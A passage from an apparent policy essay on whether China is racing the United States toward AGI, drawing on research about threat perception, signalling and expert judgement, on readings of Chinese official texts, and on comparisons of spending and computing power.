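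However, suspicion between the two publics is hard to reduce. In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) ran parallel experiments in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted people to consider four things that theorists expect to ease the security dilemma: weapons that are recognisably offensive or defensive, trade, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fears feed the other's. None of the prompts readily made respondents feel less threatened. But reading a few sentences in a questionnaire is a weak test of how years of inspections or trade would affect people.

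Even without hostility or deception, people find it hard to understand what frightens others. In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) divided 839 Americans into two groups. One rated the kinds of harm they feared from climate change or illegal immigration, and the other guessed what people concerned about the issue would say. Guessers who also thought the issue dangerous did better than chance. Those who did not were less likely than random guesses to fall within the range of real answers, although they missed it by less. Guessers did no better when they first thought about the worried people's emotions. An American official who thinks a US lead in AI threatens nobody might therefore try hard to understand Beijing's fears and still get them wrong.

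Taking another side's perspective can still encourage cooperation. Don Casler and Dylan Groves, in *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, surveyed 6,292 people about agreements with China or India on climate change and nuclear proliferation. Prompting people to consider the other country's perspective modestly raised support for cooperation, but only among those with weak party loyalties. Abbe also describes a simulated arms race in Canada, in which pairs of players had more peaceful outcomes when both took the other's perspective. Feeling sympathy for the opponent made outcomes less peaceful.

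### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

Presidents and their advisers have far more information than survey respondents, but they also choose which of it to believe. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) and her book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study three cases: British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and the Carter and Reagan administrations' assessments of the Soviet Union. She compared three explanations of how governments infer a rival's aims. The first is that they look at its military capabilities, the second is that they look at costly signals, and the third is that different people attend to different evidence because of their expectations and jobs. She found strong support for the third and mixed support for the other two.

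Leaders relied heavily on vivid information, especially face-to-face meetings, while intelligence analysts concentrated on factors such as military strength, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with Yarhi-Milo. Leaders often ignored their own experts' assessments. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo adds that policymakers sometimes overlooked signals that involved sacrifice or risk for the rival, in favour of more memorable evidence that involved less. Analysts had institutional reasons to prefer military strength, because their agencies already employed people to count weapons and could defend a count more easily than a judgement of someone's character.

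Leaders have judged rivals both well and badly after meeting them. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man whose word could be relied upon. Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev over a series of summits, and in Moscow in 1988 he said that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era. American intelligence agencies were slower to change their minds because Soviet forces were still very large. Reagan was closer to the truth than his analysts, but Chamberlain used much the same method and was disastrously wrong.

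These habits could leave China specialists with little influence. Intelligence agencies would probably watch China's chips and data centres, while a president might trust his impression of Xi Jinping. Neither requires reading what Chinese officials write for each other about AGI. But Yarhi-Milo's three cases are all Western governments judging European powers, so they can't show how Chinese leaders assess the United States.

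### Why the same signal convinces some people and not others

A costly signal works only if the other side recognises it as costly. Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun tested this in *The Price of Peace* (2020), using two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people most likely to change their minds about Iran were those who needed reassurance least, so the signal widened the disagreement among Americans.

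The earlier signalling example shows how this could happen with AI. An American official who accepts that example's numbers lowers her estimate that China seeks dominance from 40% to about 12% after a Chinese sacrifice, and favours restraint. Her colleague thinks a dominance-seeking China would fake the sacrifice four times in five, rather than the one time in five she assumes. His estimate falls only from 40% to about 35%, just above the one-third threshold, so he wants to race. Both reasoned equally well from the same act, but they disagreed about how likely a dominance-seeking China would be to fake it.

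Experienced politicians differ in this way too. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon (2018) tested how members of Israel's parliament judged two signals that a state is willing to fight: spending money in advance and making a commitment that would be embarrassing to break. The politicians found both credible, but how credible depended on each politician's general outlook on foreign policy, not on military or political experience.

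People who send signals to a rival may overestimate how convincing they are. In three experiments by Quek (2016), which he summarises on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, players given a strong reason to stand firm were more likely to pay for a signal, but their opponents did not back down as often as the senders expected. Quek's later experiments (2021) suggest one way round this. All four types of costly signal he tested could be credible when they were expensive, but one also worked when it was cheap. With that type, the sender pays at the start and can recover some of the cost later through its own conduct. For example, Beijing might pay to build data centres that would recover their cost only if it used them for ordinary commercial services. It is less certain that such a signal would reassure a rival as well as it shows determination.

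Governments usually decide in groups, which may make them harder to persuade. Carly Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) found that groups began with higher estimates of an opponent's resolve than individuals, and changed them less in response to new information. If that also applies to judgements about an opponent's aims, research on China would have the most influence before officials settle on a view.

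In *The Damocles Delusion*, Caleb Pomeroy finds that a sense of their country's power leads people to rely more on gut feeling and so to exaggerate threats. His evidence comes from experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites, and an analysis of Cold War texts. Structural theories usually expect weakness to cause fear. If Pomeroy is right, an AI breakthrough could make the country that achieved it more afraid of its rival, even though it had become safer.

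### Whether the specialists know enough

Officials might reasonably doubt what China specialists tell them. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. They made tens of thousands of forecasts over almost two decades, typically by giving the probabilities that something would stay about the same, go up or go down. On average, they did little better than someone who gave each outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. They did far better than undergraduates who had been given brief information, but specialists were hardly more accurate in their own fields than well-informed people from other fields.

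How the experts thought affected their accuracy more than what they knew. Those Tetlock called foxes, who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds, forecast better than those he called hedgehogs, who explained events through one big idea. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts about their own subject, because they could use their knowledge to defend a favourite theory. A lifelong China specialist with a single theory of Xi might therefore predict Chinese AI policy less well than a careful generalist who reads widely.

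The specialists can reply that Tetlock tested forecasts of events, while much of their work describes the present. A historian who can't predict the next election may still know what the current government believes. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, for example, were describing existing policy when they wrote that Beijing had not made AGI a national target, and a reader with good Chinese could check many of their sources.

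This reply is partly right, but people can be wrong about the present too. Kertzer and colleagues (2026) compared 4,852 American foreign policy professionals with 13,687 members of the public, using seven pairs of surveys between 2004 and 2024. The professionals consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was, even though they were judging the current opinions of their own compatriots, whom they could freely ask. Abbe describes a study in which British and American students overestimated how strongly Chinese students held collectivist values. Neither study tested China specialists, who might have judged the Chinese students' values more accurately.

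David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) reported more encouraging results on forecasting. They examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them very accurate, with senior analysts doing better than junior ones. The analysts were usually answering questions that arose in their work, which may have been easier than Tetlock's questions. Expertise may therefore be more useful for regularly monitoring a programme than for predicting a sharp change in it.

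American policy also depends on forecasts of what Beijing would do, for example if Washington slowed down or if there were a breakthrough in 2028. A description of China's present aims doesn't establish those responses. The probability q in the models is one such forecast. Specialists can supply evidence for it, but Tetlock's results are a good reason to ask for their estimates in numbers, check those estimates against what happens, and distrust anyone who relies on a single theory.

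Even specialists who judge a rival's intentions accurately may not say what they think. For *Under Pressure*, a draft paper, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed 495 people at American think tanks and similar organisations in 2023 and interviewed 55 foreign policy professionals. Of those surveyed, 108 (about 22%) said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy, usually more confrontational ones. The researchers also asked a random half of respondents to give their names. This did not make answers more hawkish across the whole sample, but it did among those who had experienced pressure. Interviewees described framing their advice in terms of threats to make it more persuasive.

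The survey's response rate was only 6.3%, and people with a grievance may have been keener to answer. Respondents also held a wide range of views on China, so dissent in Washington is not being silenced altogether. But a president who hears from ten advisers could mistake their caution about their careers for ten independent judgements that China is hostile.

### Public opinion and the people who decide

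In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% wanted development to be as fast as possible even with fewer rules. AI researchers also show limited enthusiasm for a race to AGI. In a 2025 survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, most of them academics, 77% gave priority to systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. Respondents to both surveys were stating their own preferences, and someone who prefers a slower pace could still back a race if convinced that China would not slow down.

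Abbe cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans with a favourable view of China rose from 14% in 2023 to 27% in 2026, though 71% still had an unfavourable one. The 2016 experiments predate the pandemic and the worst of this hostility, so Americans today might respond to a Chinese gesture less generously than the respondents did.

Public samples are a better guide to leaders than one might expect. Kertzer (2022) compared how elites and ordinary citizens responded to 162 matched experimental treatments and found that political scientists exaggerate the differences between them. But researchers can't run experiments on Xi Jinping's inner circle, whose members see secret intelligence, have risen through a party that selects for particular beliefs, and talk to each other before they decide. Chinese citizens may also be careful about what they say in surveys, which makes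 it harder to know whether their answers reflect their own suspicions or the official line.

Public opinion can still affect what leaders are able to do. In a 2015 experiment in China, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested how the public would react if its leader made concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose if the leader cited the cost of conflict to China's development or accepted United Nations mediation, but fell if he backed down under American military threats. A Chinese leader who privately wanted to slow AI development might therefore find it easier to do so under a mutual agreement than if the United States tried to force him.

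## What Chinese documents and statements reveal about AI aims

Researchers can't survey Xi Jinping's inner circle, so they read what it publishes. China's leaders direct a party of about 100 million members partly through meeting summaries, plans and newspaper articles, and specialists have developed ways to infer the leaders' aims from these texts. But specialists reading the same texts, and sometimes the same sentence, have reached opposite conclusions about what the leaders want from AGI.

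### How specialists read an official text

Specialists first ask who issued a text. The Politburo, a group of 24 senior officials led by Xi, outranks the State Council, China's cabinet, which in turn outranks ministries and local governments. A signed newspaper article commits only its author, although party editors decide what to print. The most authoritative texts are often short and vague. For example, the Politburo holds "collective study sessions", in which an outside expert leads a discussion of one topic. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) explains that these sessions can signal which issues the leaders consider important, but outsiders have to rely mainly on a summary by the state news agency.

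Specialists therefore look at how officials interpret a new phrase after it appears. People's Daily, the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, may publish an explanation for the officials who have to act on it. Ministries then turn the phrase into tasks and budgets, which show what those officials thought their superiors wanted. Each step adds detail but comes from people with less authority, so a modest ministry project could mean either that the leaders' aims are modest or that the ministry misunderstood its orders.

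Translation can cause mistakes about what Chinese documents mean by AGI. The Chinese term usually translated as AGI is 通用人工智能, which combines a word for "general-purpose" with the ordinary term for AI. Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that translators also render it as "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on the context. More careful translation would not settle which one an official meant, because experts have no agreed definition either. Liu Yongmou, in an article on the "complex faces" of the term, found that technical writing about AGI does not define it consistently.

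### One phrase, from the Politburo to a ministry

On 28 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo met to discuss the economy. One sentence of the official summary told officials to take the development of 通用人工智能 seriously, create a good environment for innovation and guard against risks. According to Heide, no Politburo summary had promoted such systems before. English-language newspapers translated the term as AGI, which the South China Morning Post explained as a more powerful version of current AI.

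Some Chinese readers thought the Politburo meant something ambitious by the phrase. In a research note published that day, analysts at a Chinese brokerage defined it as machines that think like people and can do many kinds of work. Yet the areas they advised investors to watch were everyday ones: smart cars, smart homes, household appliances, buildings, medicine, elderly care and education.

A couple of months later, People's Daily published an article distinguishing specialised AI, which performs particular tasks, from general AI. In a passage translated by the analyst Kyle Chan in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), the article's author writes that general AI is "also known as strong AI", a common name for AI that matches human intelligence in general. Such a system, the author writes, could reason by analogy as people do and solve unfamiliar problems creatively. This is more ambitious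 than the interpretation of the Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate, who uses the article to argue that the leaders meant only systems that can do several tasks, and adds that its author thought such systems were still at an early stage. Chan reaches a similar conclusion to the Skeptic's.

The People's Daily article gives some support to both readings. Its author seems to have had something more capable than a chatbot in mind, but the passage Chan quotes does not mention superintelligence, runaway self-improvement or a contest to get there first.

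That August, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) showed how it interpreted the phrase in a notice inviting organisations to volunteer for tasks in four "future industries": the metaverse, humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and 通用人工智能. The task list for 通用人工智能 has twelve items.

| Group | Tasks | Examples of targets for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Chips, computing clusters, datasets, risk-control software | A cluster that can grow to at least 1,024 chips; 10 terabytes of general text |
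| Products | Large models for language, speech, vision and mixed media | Language models at an advanced world level in Chinese and English; a mixed-media model with a trillion parameters |
| Applications | Manufacturing, public services, scientific research, information security | Use by at least ten manufacturers; software that handles at least 30 kinds of security task |

ChinaTalk's Skeptic calls the 1,024 chips a "rounding error" next to American clusters of 100,000. The ministry set 1,024 as a minimum, so officials could have wanted a larger cluster, but they probably had one of about that size in mind. They also asked for a chip that could perform 500 trillion operations a second and a cluster that could perform more than 500 quadrillion, and 1,024 such chips would perform 512 quadrillion.

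The list reveals less about how much money China was willing to spend than about what officials wanted from AI. MIIT named no sum, and it asked the local governments and other bodies that recommended applicants to increase their own support. The choice of tasks shows that officials wanted Chinese models to catch up with the best foreign ones and then help factories, hospitals and laboratories. They also put general AI alongside the metaverse, treating it as one promising industry among several.

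The city of Beijing acted sooner, though specialists disagree about what its plans meant. Within weeks of the Politburo meeting, the city government announced plans to pool computing power and data for companies building large models, and to support research on reasoning, AI agents and making AI follow human intentions. Heide saw a clear shift towards the approach of DeepMind and OpenAI. Chan, reading one of the same documents in 2026, found that "AI" and "AGI" were almost interchangeable in it and that the city expected no radical transformation of society. Both could be right, because the city could want the kind of model that OpenAI was building without sharing OpenAI's expectations of what it would become.

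Officials have not used the label consistently since. The main priorities in MIIT's 2025 round of tasks included "AI + manufacturing" and smart equipment. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2025) kept the 通用人工智能 label but applied it to robots, scientific research, spatial intelligence, groups of cooperating AI systems and brain-inspired computing.

Together, these documents are good evidence that the Politburo's sentence started a drive to catch up in large models and put them to use, but poor evidence that it started a race to superintelligence. They reveal little about what Chinese leaders would want if they came to believe superintelligence was possible soon.

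### What leaders and ministries emphasise

Most of the evidence that China's aims are limited comes from its leaders and ministries. Chan notes that the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, mentions 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) only once, in a phrase about mathematical models. The government's main AI policy is now the AI+ initiative, whose name ChinaTalk's Skeptic jokes means "AI + literally anything but AGI". It promotes the use of AI in fields such as manufacturing, science, education and health care.

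In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point out that the government pushed AI+ harder after Chinese companies matched leading Western models in 2024. A government determined to reach AGI first might instead have used that success to justify a crash programme. They also cite a 2024 resolution on reform, drafted by Xi and other Politburo members, which is mainly about economic development and technological bottlenecks but includes a proposal for a system to oversee AI security. They write that the advisers who doubt AGI is imminent see today's methods as a promising step towards it but probably not enough to reach it.

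Regulation has also sometimes slowed Chinese companies. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023 but had to wait months for rules and a licence before releasing it to the public. ChinaTalk's Skeptic sees this as a sign that the government is willing to put control before speed. But a government can delay a product's public release without restricting the laboratory's research, so the delay is better evidence of its approach to deployment than of its approach to research.

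Chan adds that Chinese officials seem to see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and that AI+ resembles the "Internet+" initiative of 2015. He says that nobody won the internet and that countries competed over who could make the most of it. Some Chinese technologists also expect to catch up quickly if the United States gets ahead. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a conference in Beijing that Chinese teams can rapidly copy a technical approach once someone has shown it works. If Beijing believes this, it has less reason to race. In the RAND model, a country's gain from speeding up on its own depends on how much better coming first is than coming second, and if Yao is right, that difference is small.

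In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan argues that Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into machines such as cars and robots. But he attributes this partly to necessity, because they can't get as many advanced chips as their American rivals. Their present aims might therefore change if they could buy more chips, since a company that can't build an enormous data centre has good reason to praise efficient models.

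Xi's speech to a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025 shows that limited aims can coexist with intense competition. According to the Chinese summary, he called for an "application-oriented" approach, and Chan observes that he did not mention AGI. But he also wanted China to gain the initiative and win an advantage in AI. He told officials to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software, using the "new whole-nation system", a term for mobilising state and private resources behind a national goal. The introduction to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) describes this as a call for superiority. Xi evidently wants China to lead in AI, but the speech does not tie that aim to building AGI first.

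### What companies and scientists say

Most of the evidence that China is pursuing AGI comes from company leaders and scientists, so people who disagree about China's aims are partly disagreeing about who speaks for China.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that "our destination is AGI". He used the English abbreviation, so the term needed no translation. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, was even clearer in an autumn 2025 presentation, saying that AI would surpass human-level ability and become a superintelligence that could improve itself. Yang Zhilin has said he named his company, Moonshot, after its mission to reach AGI.

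Other Chinese executives are less enthusiastic. Robin Li of Baidu has said that today's most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to build it. Those who do promise AGI have a commercial interest in it, as their American counterparts do. Wu's company rents out computing power, and he has argued that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of global economic output. His statements show that a major Chinese company wants to build AGI, but not that the government has told it to.

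Johnson (2025), in the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief, goes further and treats Wu's remarks and the launch of DeepSeek's R1 model as signs that the party-state now sees general intelligence as "both attainable and necessary". That conclusion needs evidence that officials share Wu's view. Johnson's description of how the system works is more persuasive. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and it expects companies like Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products. Companies could then pursue AGI with public help even if no leader made it an official target.

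There is little sign so far that company leaders have persuaded officials to adopt AGI as a goal. Liang met Premier Li Qiang in January 2025, reportedly to discuss the government's annual work report. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that in the report, the government then promised to expand AI+, the use of large models, and AI-enabled phones and computers. If Liang hoped to persuade Li to back AGI, he seems to have failed.

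The strongest evidence against the limited reading is an article by the scientist Gao Wen, *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, published in People's Daily on 24 February 2025 and reposted in full by Laoyaoba. Gao directs Pengcheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and once briefed Xi on AI. He writes that the world is moving from weak AI to strong AI, which he expects to have disruptive effects on everything, and that whoever makes the breakthrough first will control the direction of future development. Unlike the doubtful advisers whom Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe, he expects large models to remain the main route to general AI for the foreseeable future.

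This resembles the American belief in a decisive advantage, though Gao is writing about leading AI development rather than being able to defeat every rival. Most of his recommendations are familiar ones, such as more Chinese-made chips, a national computing network, open-source models, and AI for driving and medicine. The newspaper presented the article as a study of Xi's statements on AI, which suggests that its editors considered Gao's views compatible with Xi's. But Xi did not write it, and Gao's laboratory might benefit from the spending he recommends. The laboratory is a partner of Huawei, which makes AI chips, according to the translator's introduction to the article.

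William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), question the assumption that applications and AGI are alternatives. They have studied Chinese research on routes to AGI that depend less on ever larger language models. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes how exposing AI to real-world problems there supports China's "march to general AI". On this view, a robot working in a busy factory may learn things that a language model cannot learn from text. AI+ could then be a path to AGI as well as an economic policy.

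Some Chinese institutions do take such a path. Chan mentions the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a state-run laboratory founded by Song-Chun Zhu, formerly of the University of California, Los Angeles, to pursue AGI through brain-inspired methods. Shanghai's 2025 list of tasks would fit this approach too.

Almost anything could be counted as evidence for this argument. If large data centres and factory robots both show that China wants AGI, no Chinese AI policy would be evidence against it. It would be fairer to ask why officials chose a project. If planners in Wuhan picked applications for what AI systems could learn from them, that would support Hannas and Chang. If they picked the ones that would help local industry most, the simpler economic explanation would be enough.

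### Official language in 2026

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, continues the emphasis on using AI. Brookings reports that it makes "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots and other machines, a target industry. DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan describes measures to reduce waste. The plan calls for "orderly construction" of data centres because local governments had hurried to build them to meet official targets, often without checking whether there was enough electricity or demand. It also promotes public cloud services, because only about 28% of Chinese organisations use the cloud, compared with about 60% in the United States.

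This concern for efficiency supports the limited reading, because a government in a hurry to reach AGI might tolerate some wasted data centres. But central control over where data centres go would also make it easier to concentrate computing power later, so the policy is also consistent with a government that is not racing now but wants to be able to start later.

Superintelligence is coming up more often in official circles. The party's theory journal, for example, has warned about an intelligence explosion. As ChinaTalk's Believer argues, people who thought such AI impossible would have no reason to fear it. The warning therefore suggests that some people close to the party leadership take superintelligence seriously. It doesn't show that they want to build it, and they could be worried mainly about American companies.

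The two governments also described their September 2026 summit differently. American officials spoke of a dialogue on superintelligence. Reuters reported that Beijing valued Washington's use of the term, but China's own statement called the talks an AI dialogue. The American account alone therefore does not establish that Beijing accepted the American view of what was at stake. China's more cautious wording could mean that its officials doubt superintelligence is near, or simply that they prefer not to endorse an American phrase.

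Beijing's response to that month's calls for companies to slow the most advanced AI is harder to determine. The Korea Times described Beijing as suspicious of them. But in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion piece for the state-run magazine Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná likened the rivalry to a "technological security dilemma" and recommended regular talks to keep it under control.

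Paraná's argument is much like Jervis's, but a signed article in an English-language magazine has very little authority. It shows what the editors were happy for foreigners to read. A specialist looking for a change in policy would give more weight to a Politburo summary, an explanation in People's Daily or a ministry's instructions to AI companies.

Beijing's policy on AI exports may soon provide a clearer test of whether its public statements predict its conduct. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi again praised open-source AI and described AI as a public good. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the heads of Chinese laboratories said they had felt no government pressure to stop releasing their models openly. But there were reports that Beijing was considering limits on exports of its most advanced models. If it imposed them, analysts would have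 reason to place less trust in its statements about openness.

### Counting phrases in 12,000 articles

Tracing one phrase from office to office is slow, and a specialist might choose a phrase that suits a favourite theory. In *What Does China Want?*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) tried to reduce that risk by using computer-assisted analysis of 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches. They studied China's aims in general rather than its aims for AI. They took account of their sources' rank by using People's Daily, the party journal Qiushi, and speeches by Xi and other senior officials, according to the extracts in Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*.

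"What Does China Want?" examines three phrases from Chinese rhetoric: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". It concludes that China is a status quo power that worries more about the stability of its regime than about expanding abroad. It describes China's aims as limited and long-standing, and concerned mainly with its borders, sovereignty and foreign trade. If so, China is much closer to seeking security than to seeking dominance.

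The journal International Security published several critical letters in 2026. In *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argue that counting how often a phrase appears can miss crucial evidence. Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms, so a search for the country's name will miss much of the hostility. In another letter, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) objects that the data show what China says it wants, which may not be what it actually wants. Kang and colleagues had conceded that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric.

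Ghiselli and Hall's criticism applies even more strongly to AI. A search for 通用人工智能 would miss Liang's "AGI" because he used English letters, and it would miss Gao's most striking sentence because he wrote "strong AI" instead. It would also count every local plan that used the term for ordinary large models. In June 2023, for example, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science, mentioned the opportunities and challenges of "general artificial intelligence" while calling for international cooperation. He could have left out "general" without changing his point. Counts of the term might therefore rise because the label had become fashionable, or stay low despite real interest in human-level AI.

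Large samples are still useful because they make it harder to build a theory on one alarming quotation, and they can show when official language changes. Someone then has to read the passages around each change to find out what it means.

### Deceiving foreigners and instructing officials

Both methods depend on public texts, which the government could use to deceive. Kang and colleagues reply that Chinese leaders repeat the same peaceful claims to their own people, including primary school children. Whether or not the leaders are sincere, they want citizens to believe these claims. Pekingnology adds that this makes the claims harder to abandon, because leaders who visibly contradicted them would suffer politically at home.

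Gruffydd-Jones answers that what leaders want people to believe is still not what they themselves believe. A reader commenting on the Pekingnology article similarly argues that countries seeking dominance have rarely said so beforehand, and have usually talked about protecting trade, resisting imperialism or recovering lost territory. The reader suspects that China's official statements would look much the same whether or not it wanted hegemony.

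An example with invented numbers shows how the way ministries direct their AI effort can be stronger evidence of China's aims than peaceful speeches. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that China is racing towards superintelligence. If China would always make peaceful speeches when not racing, and would make them 95% of the time when racing, hearing one should lower the estimate only to 39%. If the analyst then learns that ministries put most of their AI effort into factories and hospitals, and the chance of that is 90% if China is not racing but only one in three if it is, the estimate should fall to about 20%.

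Instructions to officials can therefore be better evidence than speeches about peace, because false instructions would hinder a leader's real aims. A leader who secretly wanted AGI but told every province to put AI into factories would get a lot of factory software and lose engineers, chips and time. Chinese officials do respond to such instructions, sometimes too eagerly, as the surplus data centres show. The Politburo's sentence in April 2023 led to municipal plans within weeks and ministry tasks within four months.

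This does not rule out a secret programme alongside the public one. Soviet public instructions, for instance, revealed nothing about secret work on biological weapons. Chan doubts that Beijing is hiding a similar AGI project. He points out that state laboratories put AGI in their names, and that a government trying to conceal its interest would probably stop company leaders from discussing it so freely. This is good evidence that Beijing is not hiding all interest in AGI, but weaker evidence against a small secret project, which open discussion among companies could help disguise.

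How much warning the texts would give depends on how China organised a race. If it needed many companies, provinces and ministries to change what they were doing, it would have to tell them, and specialists would probably notice the new instructions. If a few trusted laboratories with enough computing power could do the work, leaders could give the order privately and leave the public documents unchanged.

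## What spending, chips and each side's reactions reveal

Leaders can give an order in private, but a large AI project also needs money, chips, buildings and electricity, which are harder to hide. China is spending far less on these than the United States. It is hard to tell why, because a giant data centre would go unbuilt whether the government didn't want it or couldn't get the chips to fill it.

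### Spending, computing power and the capability gap

Most published figures describe companies rather than countries. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares the investment plans of some of the largest companies, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate of chip production. The figures for the largest clusters (groups of chips that work together to train a model) are less trustworthy because they come from *Opposing Data Centers*, a blog post attacking people who resist new data centres.

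| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned investment in AI | $650 billion in 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Over $53 billion over three years by Alibaba | Brookings |
| Total computing power of chips made in 2026, with Nvidia's output as 100 | Nvidia: 100 | Huawei: 4 | Anthropic |
| Largest known cluster | 200,000 chips | About 30,000 chips | *Opposing Data Centers* |

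Two of the American figures are already out of date. After first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put the four companies' plans for 2026 at about $725 billion. Alibaba's plan averages about $18 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what each of the four now plans to spend on average. The 200,000 chips belong to Elon Musk's company xAI, which has since built a bigger site, Colossus 2. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of data centres lists it as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts.

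Estimates of each country's total computing power vary widely. *Opposing Data Centers* gives the United States about 74% of the world's AI computing power and China 14%, a ratio of about five to one, but it also quotes chip counts that imply a ratio of 99 to one. A study cited by Anthropic projects that the United States will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its export controls. All three estimates put the United States well ahead, but they differ too much to support precise calculations.

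The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller. Graylin puts it at two to three months, down from 12 to 14. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more and called such estimates uncertain. Each estimate fits its author's view on chip controls, since Graylin argues that denying China chips hasn't worked and Anthropic wants stricter controls. On the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in late September 2026. That month, according to SiliconANGLE, Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of the other leading models that anyone can download. A gap in points can't be converted precisely into months, and companies in both countries don't release all their models publicly. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic released its powerful Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

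American companies are therefore spending many times as much as Chinese ones to stay a few months ahead. Chinese engineers have become very good at getting by with less hardware. According to Brookings, Alibaba stores the numbers inside its models less precisely, which can halve the memory they need. Chinese companies also learn from American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Brookings thinks distillation explains only part of Chinese laboratories' success, because they also publish real innovations.

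### Why a missing cluster proves little

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that China is racing to AGI. Out of 200 equally likely scenarios, China would be racing in 100. She then learns that China has no cluster to match the largest American ones. Suppose China would lack one in 90 of the 100 scenarios where it isn't racing. A racing China would want such a cluster but might not be able to get the chips, so suppose it would lack one in 60 of the other 100. China then lacks a giant cluster in 150 scenarios and is racing in 60 of them, so the chance that it is racing falls only from 50% to 40%.

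If a racing China could buy all the chips it wanted, perhaps only 10% of the racing Chinas would lack a giant cluster. Then 10 of the 100 Chinas without one would be racing, so the chance that China is racing would fall to 10%. The analyst sees no giant cluster in either case, but that is much stronger evidence against racing if chips are plentiful.

She may not know which case applies, because Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent computing power abroad. If she thinks the two cases equally likely, she should expect a racing China to lack a giant cluster 35% of the time, and seeing no such cluster should lower her estimate of the chance of a race to 28%. The small capability gap weakens the evidence further, because a racing China that could stay close to the leaders without a giant cluster might not build one. If a racing China would lack one 80% of the time, its absence lowers the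 chance of a race only to 47%.

Decisions that a chip shortage doesn't force are better evidence of whether China is racing. A government with too few chips for a giant project could still gather the ones it had in one place, and would have good reason to if it were in a hurry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. Of the 60 racing and 90 non-racing Chinas, suppose that 30% of the racing ones and 90% of the others would leave their chips scattered. That leaves 18 racing and 81 non-racing, so the chance of a race falls from 40% to about 18%. This is evidence against a state-run project, but weaker evidence about Alibaba or DeepSeek, which could pursue AGI with their own chips.

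Travellers' reports also suggest that China was not racing. The physicist Steve Hsu met Chinese investors, officials and researchers in 2024 and described no interest in an AI arms race, partly because people were confident that China could catch up later. Hsu has long predicted that China would overtake the West in science, so one might expect him to find a race if there was one. His account is second-hand, from a comment by the writer Gwern republished with Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, and it predates the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025.

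### What Beijing did when it could buy better chips

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, which could ease China's chip shortage. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but it was about six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to satisfy earlier export controls. If a lack of chips had been the only thing holding China back, Beijing should have welcomed the decision.

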